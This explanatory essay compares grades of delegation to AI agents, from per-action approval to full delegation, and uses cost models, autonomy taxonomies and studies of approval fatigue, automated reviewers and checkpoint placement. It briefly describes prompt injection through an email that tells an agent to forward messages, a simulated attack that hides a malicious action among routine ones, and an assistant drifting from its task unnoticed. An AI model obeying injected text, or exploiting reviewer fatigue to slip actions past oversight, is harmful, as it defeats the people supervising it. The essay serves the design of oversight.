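# Graded delegation of action to AI agents and the evidence each grade demands

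## Four ways to delegate action to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a task. It might run a program, edit a file, change a database entry or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to choose how to reach the goal rather than follow fixed steps as an ordinary script would.

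An AI agent's grade of delegation is how much it may do before a person must decide something. Four grades cover most current practice: the agent can ask before each action (per-action approval), ask once for a group of actions (batched approval), act while somebody can stop it (supervisory veto), or act alone within fixed limits (full delegation). Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of underwater machines.

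Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. A high benchmark score therefore isn't enough to decide which grade of delegation to use.

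### Why an action differs from an answer

A chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it, though that person may be careless or trust bad advice. An AI agent's action can take effect without that person. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, a model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it. If the model has access to the expense system, an amount it misreads goes into the company's accounts.

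Actions also build on one another, so an agent that misjudges step two works from that mistake in steps three to thirty. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A chatbot that follows these instructions writes something odd, but an agent with access to the mailbox may send the messages.

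Suppose a company asks an agent to find every customer who has bought nothing for five years, delete their records, and email them to say their accounts are closed. The search finds 1,200 customers, but sixty of them still buy through a reseller whose sales aren't recorded in the company's database. The agent has followed its instructions exactly, and it is about to tell these sixty paying customers that they no longer have accounts.

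### The four grades

The four ways to delegate action differ mainly in whether the person decides before, during or after the action, and in what happens if the person says nothing.

| Grade | When a person decides | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Before each action | The action does not happen |
| Batched approval | Before a group of actions takes effect | No action in the group takes effect |
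| Supervisory veto | During a set delay, or while the agent runs | The agent goes ahead |
| Full delegation | Afterwards | The agent has already acted |

**Per-action approval.** Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires the company's office agent, Work, to get approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. The customer job would produce 2,400 requests, one for each deletion and one for each email. At ten seconds each, approving them would take six hours and forty minutes. Each request names a customer, so an employee who knows the reseller's clients could catch all sixty mistakes if they read every request carefully. The usual concern is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. Smaller jobs raise it too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that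 a single request to rework a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

Per-action approval can be far coarser than it sounds if the software counts each tool call as one action, however much the call does. The agent could also delete all 1,200 records with one database command, which would then need only one approval.

**Batched approval.** The person deliberately approves a group of actions together. They may approve a plan, which describes work the agent has not started, or staged changes, which the agent has prepared but not put into effect.

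Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the plan version. Anthropic says that in Plan Mode the user can review, edit and approve the whole course of action before anything happens. For the customer records, the plan might be to delete everyone with no purchase in five years and then send the attached email. Nothing in that plan looks wrong, so the approver would have to think of the reseller unprompted to catch the error. Approving a plan also leaves open how closely anyone checks its execution. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can choose in the same prompt to review each edit by hand or let an automated check take over.

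With staged changes, the agent marks the 1,200 records for deletion and leaves 1,200 emails in a drafts folder, and a person reviews them before releasing the batch. Programmers know this arrangement as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that somebody reviews before merging it into the shared code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that, where a project requires approvals, the approval of the user who asked the Copilot agent for the work doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to look. In the customer example, the approver sees actual names and may recognise a current client. However, the database and the mail system need somewhere to hold unfinished work, and the batch can go out of date before it is released. A customer who places an order on Tuesday is still on the list that the agent staged on Monday.

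**Supervisory veto.** The agent acts unless a supervisor stops it. It might announce that it will delete the records at noon tomorrow unless somebody cancels. A veto before then prevents the whole loss, but the delay also holds up every correct action. Alternatively, the supervisor can interrupt the agent while it is running, which limits the loss but can't undo what has already happened. Suppose the agent works down the list, deleting and emailing as it goes, and the supervisor spots a familiar name at customer 300. If the sixty mistakes are spread evenly, fifteen of the first 300 customers have already lost their records and received the email by mistake.

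**Full delegation.** The agent runs every night within preset limits (for example, no more than 100 deletions and one approved email text), and the company learns what it did from a weekly report. There may still be a way to shut it down. Feng and colleagues allow users of their most autonomous agents only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. This differs from a veto if nobody has the job of watching the agent while there is still time to act.

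### What silence means

Products that look alike can treat a user's silence in opposite ways. Jules, Google's coding agent, shows its plan with a button to approve it. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* adds that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. The process looks like batched approval, and it is when the user reads the plan and clicks, but a user who leaves has a veto with a deadline, possibly without knowing it.

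OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had the opposite default. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that the agent's Watch Mode paused the work when the user became inactive. This addresses a weakness of the interruption veto. When a supervisor doesn't interrupt, the software can't tell whether they are watching and content or have left, unless it checks.

Telling an agent not to ask for permission is ambiguous, because the agent could either refuse the action or go ahead with it. Claude Code has a mode for each. Its dontAsk mode refuses nearly every action that would otherwise need a prompt, while bypassPermissions allows nearly all of them. Anthropic recommends dontAsk for restricted environments where someone has defined in advance what the agent may do.

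### One job, several grades

Most jobs need different grades for different steps. In the customer clean-up, a bad draft of the email takes a minute to correct. A deletion may be recoverable, depending on the backups. A sent email cannot be taken back. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, and deleting rows from a live service's production database scored 7.

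Permission settings follow roughly these lines. Users of ChatGPT's connected apps can allow reading without a prompt while requiring one for changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email and editing or deleting a record among the actions that may need additional review, since they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the customer records, the agent could read and draft freely, submit the deletions together for one approval, and hold the emails until a person has checked the deletion list.

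Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, stopping only for irreversible actions would interrupt the average agent less than once in a hundred actions. But the average is a poor guide to any one job. In the customer clean-up, for example, half of all the changes are emails. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering, and Claude itself classified them without seeing how separate calls combined into longer sequences.

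Reading also carries some risk. An agent can pick up an injected instruction by reading the notes field in a customer's record. If it has read private data and can also send mail, it can leak that data. Permission settings usually treat reading and sending as separate actions, but this harm comes from combining them.

That is one reason to limit what an agent can reach as well as when it must ask. An agent's operating boundary is the set of tasks, tools, data and conditions within which it may act. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sets this boundary separately from the grade. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, the operating system enforces a sandbox that determines where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when it has to ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a user can set that policy to "never" and keep the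 sandbox, so the agent does what it can within the sandbox without asking. Among the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, such limits were about as common as approval prompts, with 16 letting people configure an agent's scope and 15 asking for approval at run time.

Some limits apply at every grade. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that operates a web browser, prohibits permanent deletions even when the user has chosen to skip all approvals. The company in the example could set a similar limit by giving its agent database credentials that let it mark records as deleted but not erase them.

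### When the reviewer is a machine

The one who decides does not have to be human. An automated reviewer is a program, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI had just released for Codex. When the agent asks for permission to cross the sandbox boundary, a separate agent now answers instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox and the list of actions that need approval stay the same. An action still cannot run without approval, so it does not run if its review times out.

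An automated reviewer can also replace the human one at the other grades. For batched approval, Google has added a second agent to Jules that critiques the plans no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failures, but this figure measures how well the plans work, not how many harmful plans the critic would stop. For a veto, a monitoring model could watch the deletions and halt the run at the first odd pattern. Review can also come after the work is done. When a Claude Code agent has handed part of its work to a subagent, Anthropic's reviewer checks the finished work and attaches a warning to the subagent's report if it finds a problem.

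So an automated reviewer changes who decides, but not when the decision is made. If a model answers all 2,400 requests in the customer job, the agent is still under per-action approval, but people at the company find out about the deletions afterwards, as they would under full delegation. An accurate description of such a system must give both the grade and the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. This dated quickly. OpenAI released Auto-review in the month of their survey, and Anthropic has since made automated review the default in Claude Code. (Both reviewers work inside limits that people set, so one can still argue about "alone".)

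### Evidence, monitoring and rollback

When a human decides later, or a machine decides instead, the company relies more on other protections. Before the work starts, it needs safety evidence, meaning grounds for believing that this agent, with these tools and this data, rarely makes a serious mistake. It might run the agent for a month in shadow mode, recording and scoring the proposed deletions without carrying them out. Comparing those proposals with the reseller's accounts would then reveal the sixty customers before their records were deleted. During the work, the company needs monitoring that alerts a person or program able to stop the agent in time. Afterwards, it needs rollback, the ability to return the system to its state before the agent acted.

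National cyber agencies already ask for much of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to establish ongoing visibility and assurance. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists comprehensive testing, progressive deployment, continuous monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions among the guidance's recommendations.

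The safeguards a company relies on change with the grade. A company with little evidence about its agent can still use per-action approval, if someone actually reads the requests. A delayed veto depends on monitoring, because the action goes ahead if nobody reads the notice. Under full delegation, nobody will step in at the time, so the company depends on what it learned beforehand, the operating boundary, and its ability to repair damage.

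Repair is easy to overestimate. Fully restoring last night's backup brings back the sixty records but erases every order that other customers placed this morning, and it cannot unsend the emails. The company can write again to apologise. This is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one it cannot erase. Some of the sixty customers will have moved to a competitor before the apology arrives. The harm that remains after rollback and compensation is called the residual loss.

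## How autonomy taxonomies rank these arrangements

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out their ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot to do this work alone, so they looked for arrangements that would bring some of the benefits of autonomy without requiring full autonomy. The original table runs to three pages, but most later writers use a ten-line summary, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*.

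| Level | What the computer does | Grade of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None: the person acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | None: the person acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None: the person acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None: the person acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Per-action approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervisory veto |
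| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Full delegation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Full delegation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Full delegation |
| 10 | Acts, and ignores the person | Full delegation |

Level 6 is looser in the summary than in the original. The summary requires only a "restricted time" for the veto, while the original has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it". An agent that announces at 11:55 that it will delete 1,200 customer records at noon would meet the summary's condition but probably not the original's.

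No level clearly describes a supervisor who interrupts a running agent. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 implies someone is monitoring the computer as it works, yet the original table has no function for stopping it. If the supervisor stops the clean-up of customer records at record 300, the agent has already handled the first 300 as it would at level 7.

Full delegation covers levels 7 to 10, which differ only in what people find out afterwards. A company that gets a weekly report is at level 7. If it only keeps a log that somebody may open, it is at level 8. An agent that writes its own summary and chooses what to mention comes close to level 9, and the company might not learn that it lost sixty customers until those customers tell it.

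### Batched approval and the size of a step

According to its title, the original table applies only to "a single elemental decisive step". Batched approval covers many steps, so it has no level of its own and can correctly be ranked in two ways. If the company treats the whole clean-up plan as one step, the agent is at level 5, because it acts only after approval. If each deletion counts as a step, the agent is at level 7 or higher, because it makes 1,200 deletions without asking about any individually. Staged changes can similarly be ranked in two ways, because the agent prepares the batch unsupervised but needs approval to release it.

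Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. They give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. A car that could follow the course by itself might still have been nowhere near able to fetch groceries from a shop. An autonomy level therefore means little until someone specifies the task, which for an AI agent includes how much one approval covers.

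### What the approver sees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale with separate grades for four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting). Under per-action approval, the customer agent gathers and analyses the purchase records unchecked, and a person is involved only in the decision. But the sixty mistakes come from the gathering, and an approver who sees only what the agent gathered cannot detect them from the request.

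Johnson and colleagues make a related point about the low end of the ten levels. A computer that fetches options rather than choosing among them may have more influence over the outcome than its level suggests if it can filter the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

The approval request itself also varies a great deal. In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sorted approval designs by several features that the ten levels leave out, including these four:

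| Feature | Designs in the survey |
|---|---|
| Granularity | One command, one tool call, a plan, a whole session, or a scope that depends on estimated risk |
| Trigger | Every action, a step outside the sandbox, high estimated risk, a known dangerous command, a user's own rule, or low confidence |
| Response options | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit first, approve with comments, or tiers such as warning and extra authentication |
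| Information shown | A bare question, the raw command, the command with its risk explained, a comparison of old and new text, an abstract plan, or a summary with expandable detail |

"Allow and remember" was the most common response option in production. Each use moves a type of action out of level 5, because the agent no longer has to ask. The product still appears to ask for approval of each action, but after a month of such clicks the user may have delegated most of the work without deciding to.

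The survey also found that the most common approval prompts in production, those for single commands, often show only one line of raw code. The most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. For the customer clean-up, the line might be a database command with a date in it. A programmer could work out what it does and an office manager might not, but both would be approving at level 5.

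Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, so their survey establishes which designs exist, not how well people decide when using them.

### Where the agent may act, and who takes over

SAE J3016 classifies driving automation from level 0 to level 5, based partly on the conditions in which the automation may operate and on who takes over when it can't continue. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds. At level 5, the car is no longer restricted to set conditions.

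Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels to AI agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces the result. At "partial autonomy" the agent handles a range of tasks, and a person must be ready to take control at any time. At "high autonomy" the agent handles every task in certain circumstances, and a person maintains oversight outside them. An operating boundary defines roughly these circumstances. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no equivalent of this boundary, so two agents can both be at level 7 even if one may delete a hundred records a night and the other may delete the whole database.

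The takeover question applies to any agent that runs unattended. Suppose the company's agent works at night and deletes all the records before it sends any emails, and the database fails after 700 deletions. If the company relies on a handoff to a person, somebody has to be on call and able to work out what the agent has already done. If it relies on the agent to stop safely, its engineers must decide beforehand what a safe stop is. A car can pull over, but this agent would leave 700 customers with no account and no explanation. It would be better for the agent to delete one customer's record and email that customer before starting on the next.

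People also need to know which role they have. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* cites research showing that consumers are often confused about what their cars' automation can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". A similar label would help users of AI agents, some of whom don't know they have a veto.

Assigning the takeover to a person doesn't ensure that they can manage it. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber describes the paradox that drivers get less practice because they leave minor hazards to the automation, yet remain responsible for handling the most complex and critical ones at a moment's notice.

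### Grading the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2, a collaborator shares the work with the agent, edits its plan directly and can take over its tasks. At level 3, a consultant leaves the planning to the agent but comments on the plan and can pause the work. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, lacks something such as a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, an observer can read the logs and switch the agent off.

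The user at level 4 is called an "approver", but an agent that needs approval for every action it suggests belongs at level 1. Approving a plan fits levels 2 and 3, so part of batched approval now has a place. Collaborators can take over, consultants can pause the agent and observers have an emergency switch, but the supervisory veto no longer has a place because no level is defined by the agent acting unless somebody objects.

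The user in this framework can be another AI agent, so these levels, like the four grades, don't indicate whether a person saw the action.

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Johnson and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2011 between self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A Roomba is self-sufficient because it can vacuum a room without assistance, while the Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers tightly controlled it.

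The claim holds for permissions, which software can enforce on any agent. It is weaker at level 4, where an agent that must stop for consequential actions needs the capability to recognise them. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. Fixed rules can cover some cases, such as always requiring approval before a deletion, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

### Levels and shared work

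Johnson and colleagues object mainly that levels describe how to divide a job, while people and machines that work together depend on each other throughout it. They propose listing these dependencies instead, an approach they call coactive design. When a computer needs a person's approval to act, the person depends on the computer to report what it proposes to do, why, and how confident it is, and the computer depends on the person for the approval and any constraints on the work. The list also includes help that isn't strictly necessary, such as a progress report or a warning that conditions have changed.

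In the customer clean-up, such a list would probably include the source of the sales data, and somebody filling it in might remember the reseller. Choosing between level 5 and level 6 wouldn't prompt anyone to ask about the source. The four grades of delegation are also levels, so they have the same weakness.

Defenders of levels accept part of this. In a review of papers from a 2018 journal issue on the subject, Kaber reports that Mica Endsley still finds levels useful but wants them treated as one of several variables in a broader model. According to Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over. This is a reason to keep level as a variable, since a designer who never asks how much to automate could miss the effect.

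Kaber proposes using both methods at different stages of design. Designers would use levels at the concept stage, when they are working out which divisions of labour are feasible. They would use coactive design at the detailed stage, once they know what each party can do, and again when they test prototypes.

Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. Their response to Kaber draws on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, in which human factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. Kaber's division of labour withstands this criticism if designers use levels only to describe options. They would still have to test whether moving from approval to a veto affects their own staff as a model predicts.

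### Evidence for moving up a level

Most of these taxonomies describe levels without specifying what would justify moving from one to the next. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan has since explained that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". SAE J3016 is also a classification. "Level 4" describes what a maker intends its car to do, so a badly built car can have the same label as a good one. Kaber notes that the SAE levels do not address safety. The version for AI agents in Lassiter and Bent's survey likewise does not specify how reliable an agent must be before its user can stop watching it.

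Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer has to consider how it affects the operator. The company can use the model to decide what to investigate, but the model doesn't specify what result would be good enough.

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate,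 so a company that gave its record-keeping agent access to email would have to apply again, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

An autonomy case provides evidence about how much an agent does alone, which differs from evidence that it is safe. An agent that always asks for the required signature could qualify for level 4 even if it proposed deleting the wrong sixty customers on every run. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and suggest that an autonomy case could support a safety case.

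The test that Feng and colleagues suggest has a similar limit. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. An agent built to wait for approval would stall in the first round, so the test does reflect how an agent is designed. But two agents with identical permissions could also get different levels because one is better at the tasks, so the test mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the failures do. Proposed standards such as the Agent Reliability Profile, with its tiers T0 to T4, address evidence more directly.

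Feng and colleagues suggest two possible justifications for level 5. The first is a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside. The second is a demonstration that human intervention makes the results worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow. The company could check the second in shadow mode by having an employee correct the agent's proposed deletions and comparing both lists with the reseller's accounts. If the corrections put more real customers on the deletion list than they took off it, that would be a reason to leave the employee out, but it wouldn't show that the agent's list is reliable.

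## Models of when human approval is worth its cost

A company can decide whether a grade of delegation is worth its cost by comparing the price of a review with the loss it expects the review to prevent.

### The value of one review

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, and L the residual loss if it goes ahead, including the cost of any repair work. Under full delegation, the company expects to lose p × L on each action. Under per-action approval it pays c for each review, and the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful actions (the catch rate). The reviewer will also refuse some correct actions, which costs r per action on average. The total is then c + r + (1 − d) × p × L, so approval beats full delegation when

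p × d × L > c + r

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $5,000, and a review costs $1. Full delegation then loses an average of $5 per action. If we ignore wrong refusals for now, review is worth its cost only when the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 90% saves $4.50 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate in one experiment on people reviewing AI agents, saves only $0.68, so the company would do better with no review.

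Wrong refusals raise that threshold. If the reviewer refuses 2% of correct actions, and each refusal costs $20 in delay and rework, r is about $0.40 and the reviewer has to catch 28% of incorrect ones.

Sheridan and Parasuraman applied this reasoning before AI agents existed. They used it in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults, given each one's misses and false alarms, the costs of mistakes, and how often faults occur. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same inequality for fields that software has read from a financial document. The inequality includes the errors that remain after review, which in practice include any the reviewer introduces. If those errors and the review cost are high enough, no field is worth reviewing, however unreliable the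 software.

An automated reviewer can apply this arithmetic if somebody supplies the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes 540 sessions in which a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from one to the other near that rate. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the error rate p so exactly.

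A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost, $5, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000. But a small company that can absorb a $5,000 loss might not survive a $5 million one, so it should pay more than $5 to avoid the risk of the larger loss.

### Batches and vetoes

For a batch of k actions, let C be the cost of reviewing the batch, D the share of its harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and R the average cost of wrong refusals. For a veto, let m be the cost per action of watching the agent or waiting out the delay. A stop can come too late to prevent some or all of the loss, so let s be the average share it prevents when the supervisor has recognised the problem.

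| Grade | Beats full delegation when |
|---|---|
| Per-action approval | p × d × L > c + r |
| Batched approval | k × p × D × L > C + R |
| Supervisory veto | p × d × s × L > m + r |

Fifty actions from the earlier example have an expected loss of $250. Reviewing them separately costs $50 and, at a 90% catch rate, saves $225, for a net gain of $175. If reviewing them as a batch costs $10, it yields the same net gain at a catch rate of 74%. Below that, the extra harm outweighs the time saved. Batching helps the reviewer whose catch rate is 13.6%, because the $34 saved is less than the $50 cost of separate reviews but more than the $10 cost of a batch review. This assumes that the catch rate doesn't fall any further, and people who skim a long list may well catch less. Refusals can also cause more delay, because rejecting a whole batch over one bad action holds up the other 49.

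The catch rate for a batch depends on whether its errors share a cause, so a rate measured on unrelated errors doesn't predict how a reviewer will do on errors that share one. In the customer clean-up from the first section, all sixty mistakes came from the missing reseller data. If a reviewer had an independent 13.6% chance of spotting each mistake, the chance of missing all sixty would be about 1 in 6,400, and spotting one would be reason to hold the whole batch. But a reviewer who has never heard of the reseller will miss all sixty, however carefully they read.

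For a veto with a deadline, s is the chance that the supervisor reads the notice and cancels in time. For an interruption, s depends on how much the agent has already done. Stopping the clean-up at customer 300 of 1,200 protects 45 of the 60 customers, so s is 75%. With a 90% catch rate and a $5 expected loss, a veto with the same s is worth about $3.38 per action before the cost of watching. Approval is worth $3.50 after the cost of the review, so it would be better even if watching were free. If each review cost $2, the veto would be better as long as watching cost less than $0.88 per action.

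Two scenarios in *The Law of Stop* (2026) show how a veto can become useless. In one, an agent liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can react, so s is close to zero. In the other, an assistant drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time. The supervisor has plenty of time, but no single step looks worth stopping, so d is close to zero.

### Changing the terms

Rollback lowers L. If backups fully restore nine in ten harmful changes and each attempt costs $50, a $5,000 loss falls to $550 on average. The expected loss per action then falls from $5 to $0.55, so even a perfect reviewer at $1 per action would cost more than they saved. This is a strong argument for full delegation of reversible work, but it doesn't apply to actions that rollback can't undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested YoloFS, a system that shows a coding agent its file changes after a command has run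 and leaves the agent to undo them. YoloFS led to slightly more harm than no approval at all, 21.2% against 19.7%, because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

*Shall We Approve?* also measured how better information changes approvers' decisions. Approvers who saw only the command let harm through in 44.1% of cases and wrongly blocked 52.0% of matching safe commands. Giving them the full dialogue cut harm to 17.6% but raised wrong blocks to 61.8%, so d improved while r got worse. Giving them the command and evidence of what it would change, without the dialogue, cut harm to 1.0% with no wrong blocks. A company with a weak approval process could therefore gain more by improving the information in its approval requests than by changing the grade.

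The catch rate also depends on the reviewer's workload and expectations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. If so, d will tend to fall as the agent improves, and a company that measured its reviewers' catch rate in the first month can't assume the same rate a year later.

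Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated approval fatigue with a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though the software then approved some dangerous actions by itself. In a simulated attack that hid one malicious action among routine ones, fifty routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success when the software escalated 88% of routine actions. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. Under that curve, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor after 65 reviews, the point at which a review is no longer worth its cost in the $5,000 example.

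When errors can spread, it may be worth reviewing some actions even if each review costs more than the harm that action would cause on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected harm from an unreviewed action as rising with the share of other actions that go unreviewed. In the paper's example, the harm per action starts at a third of the review cost, so the simple formula would recommend no review. Once the spread of errors is included, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper offers this as a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data.

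### Where to put the checks in a long task

A company that approves work in batches has to choose where each batch ends. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a scheduling problem.

The researchers began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most participants handled errors in a pattern the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the result with what they wanted and, if it was wrong, read the log from the start until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated the work from that step onwards. In five of the forty trials, participants failed to identify an error.

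The scheduling model gives each of these stages a time. Every step has some chance of being correct, and once one step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong until somebody repairs it. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds up:

- the time to confirm the work so far;
- if the work is correct, the expected time for the rest of the task;
- if it isn't, the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work plus the expected time for the rest, weighted by the chance that the first error came at each step.

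The algorithm starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards. At each position, it picks the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected total time. Checks end up further apart when confirmation is slow, and closer together when diagnosing errors or redoing steps is slow. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only at the last step if it gets 99% right.

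Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and the agent's error came at the same point both times. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred them.

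| Where the error came | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The checkpoints added confirmation time but reduced diagnosis by 17% and redoing by 22%. They also made each confirmation 38% shorter, since people had only the latest steps to consider. The 48 participants did not try checking every step, but the researchers simulated schedules that placed checks at random, from about one per task to one per step. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best of these.

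The model minimises only the user's time. It counts an error as the minutes needed to repair it, and assumes that the user notices every error at a checkpoint and that the agent can redo any step. Under these assumptions, a single final check makes sense for an agent that gets 99% of steps right, even though about 15% of its 16-step runs would contain an error by then. Waiting until the end loses the user a few minutes if the agent is retouching a photograph, but if step four sent an email to the wrong customer, the check comes twelve steps too late. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the model to include money and risk, and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Including L in the calculation would place a check just before an irreversible step where a mistake would be expensive.

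### How errors add up over many steps

If every step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance that they all succeed is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right and completes a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Small improvements in step accuracy therefore have large effects, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out when discussing the value of better models. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time.

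The same multiplication applies to harm. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful and it takes 1,000 actions a night, it has a 63% chance of doing something harmful each night.

Real errors aren't independent, which changes the share of tasks an agent completes without error. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and it gets every step right, while the other half are hard and it gets 90% of steps right. Its average step accuracy is 95%, as in Alenezi's example, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks without error instead of 36%, because all the errors fall in the hard tasks.

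This example shows why correlation between errors can raise the figure above 36%, although Alenezi calls 36% an upper bound because errors correlate and cascade. A cascade makes a failed run worse but can't turn a run with no errors into a failure. The true figure can still be lower than 36% if accuracy declines as a run gets longer, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that step accuracy isn't constant.

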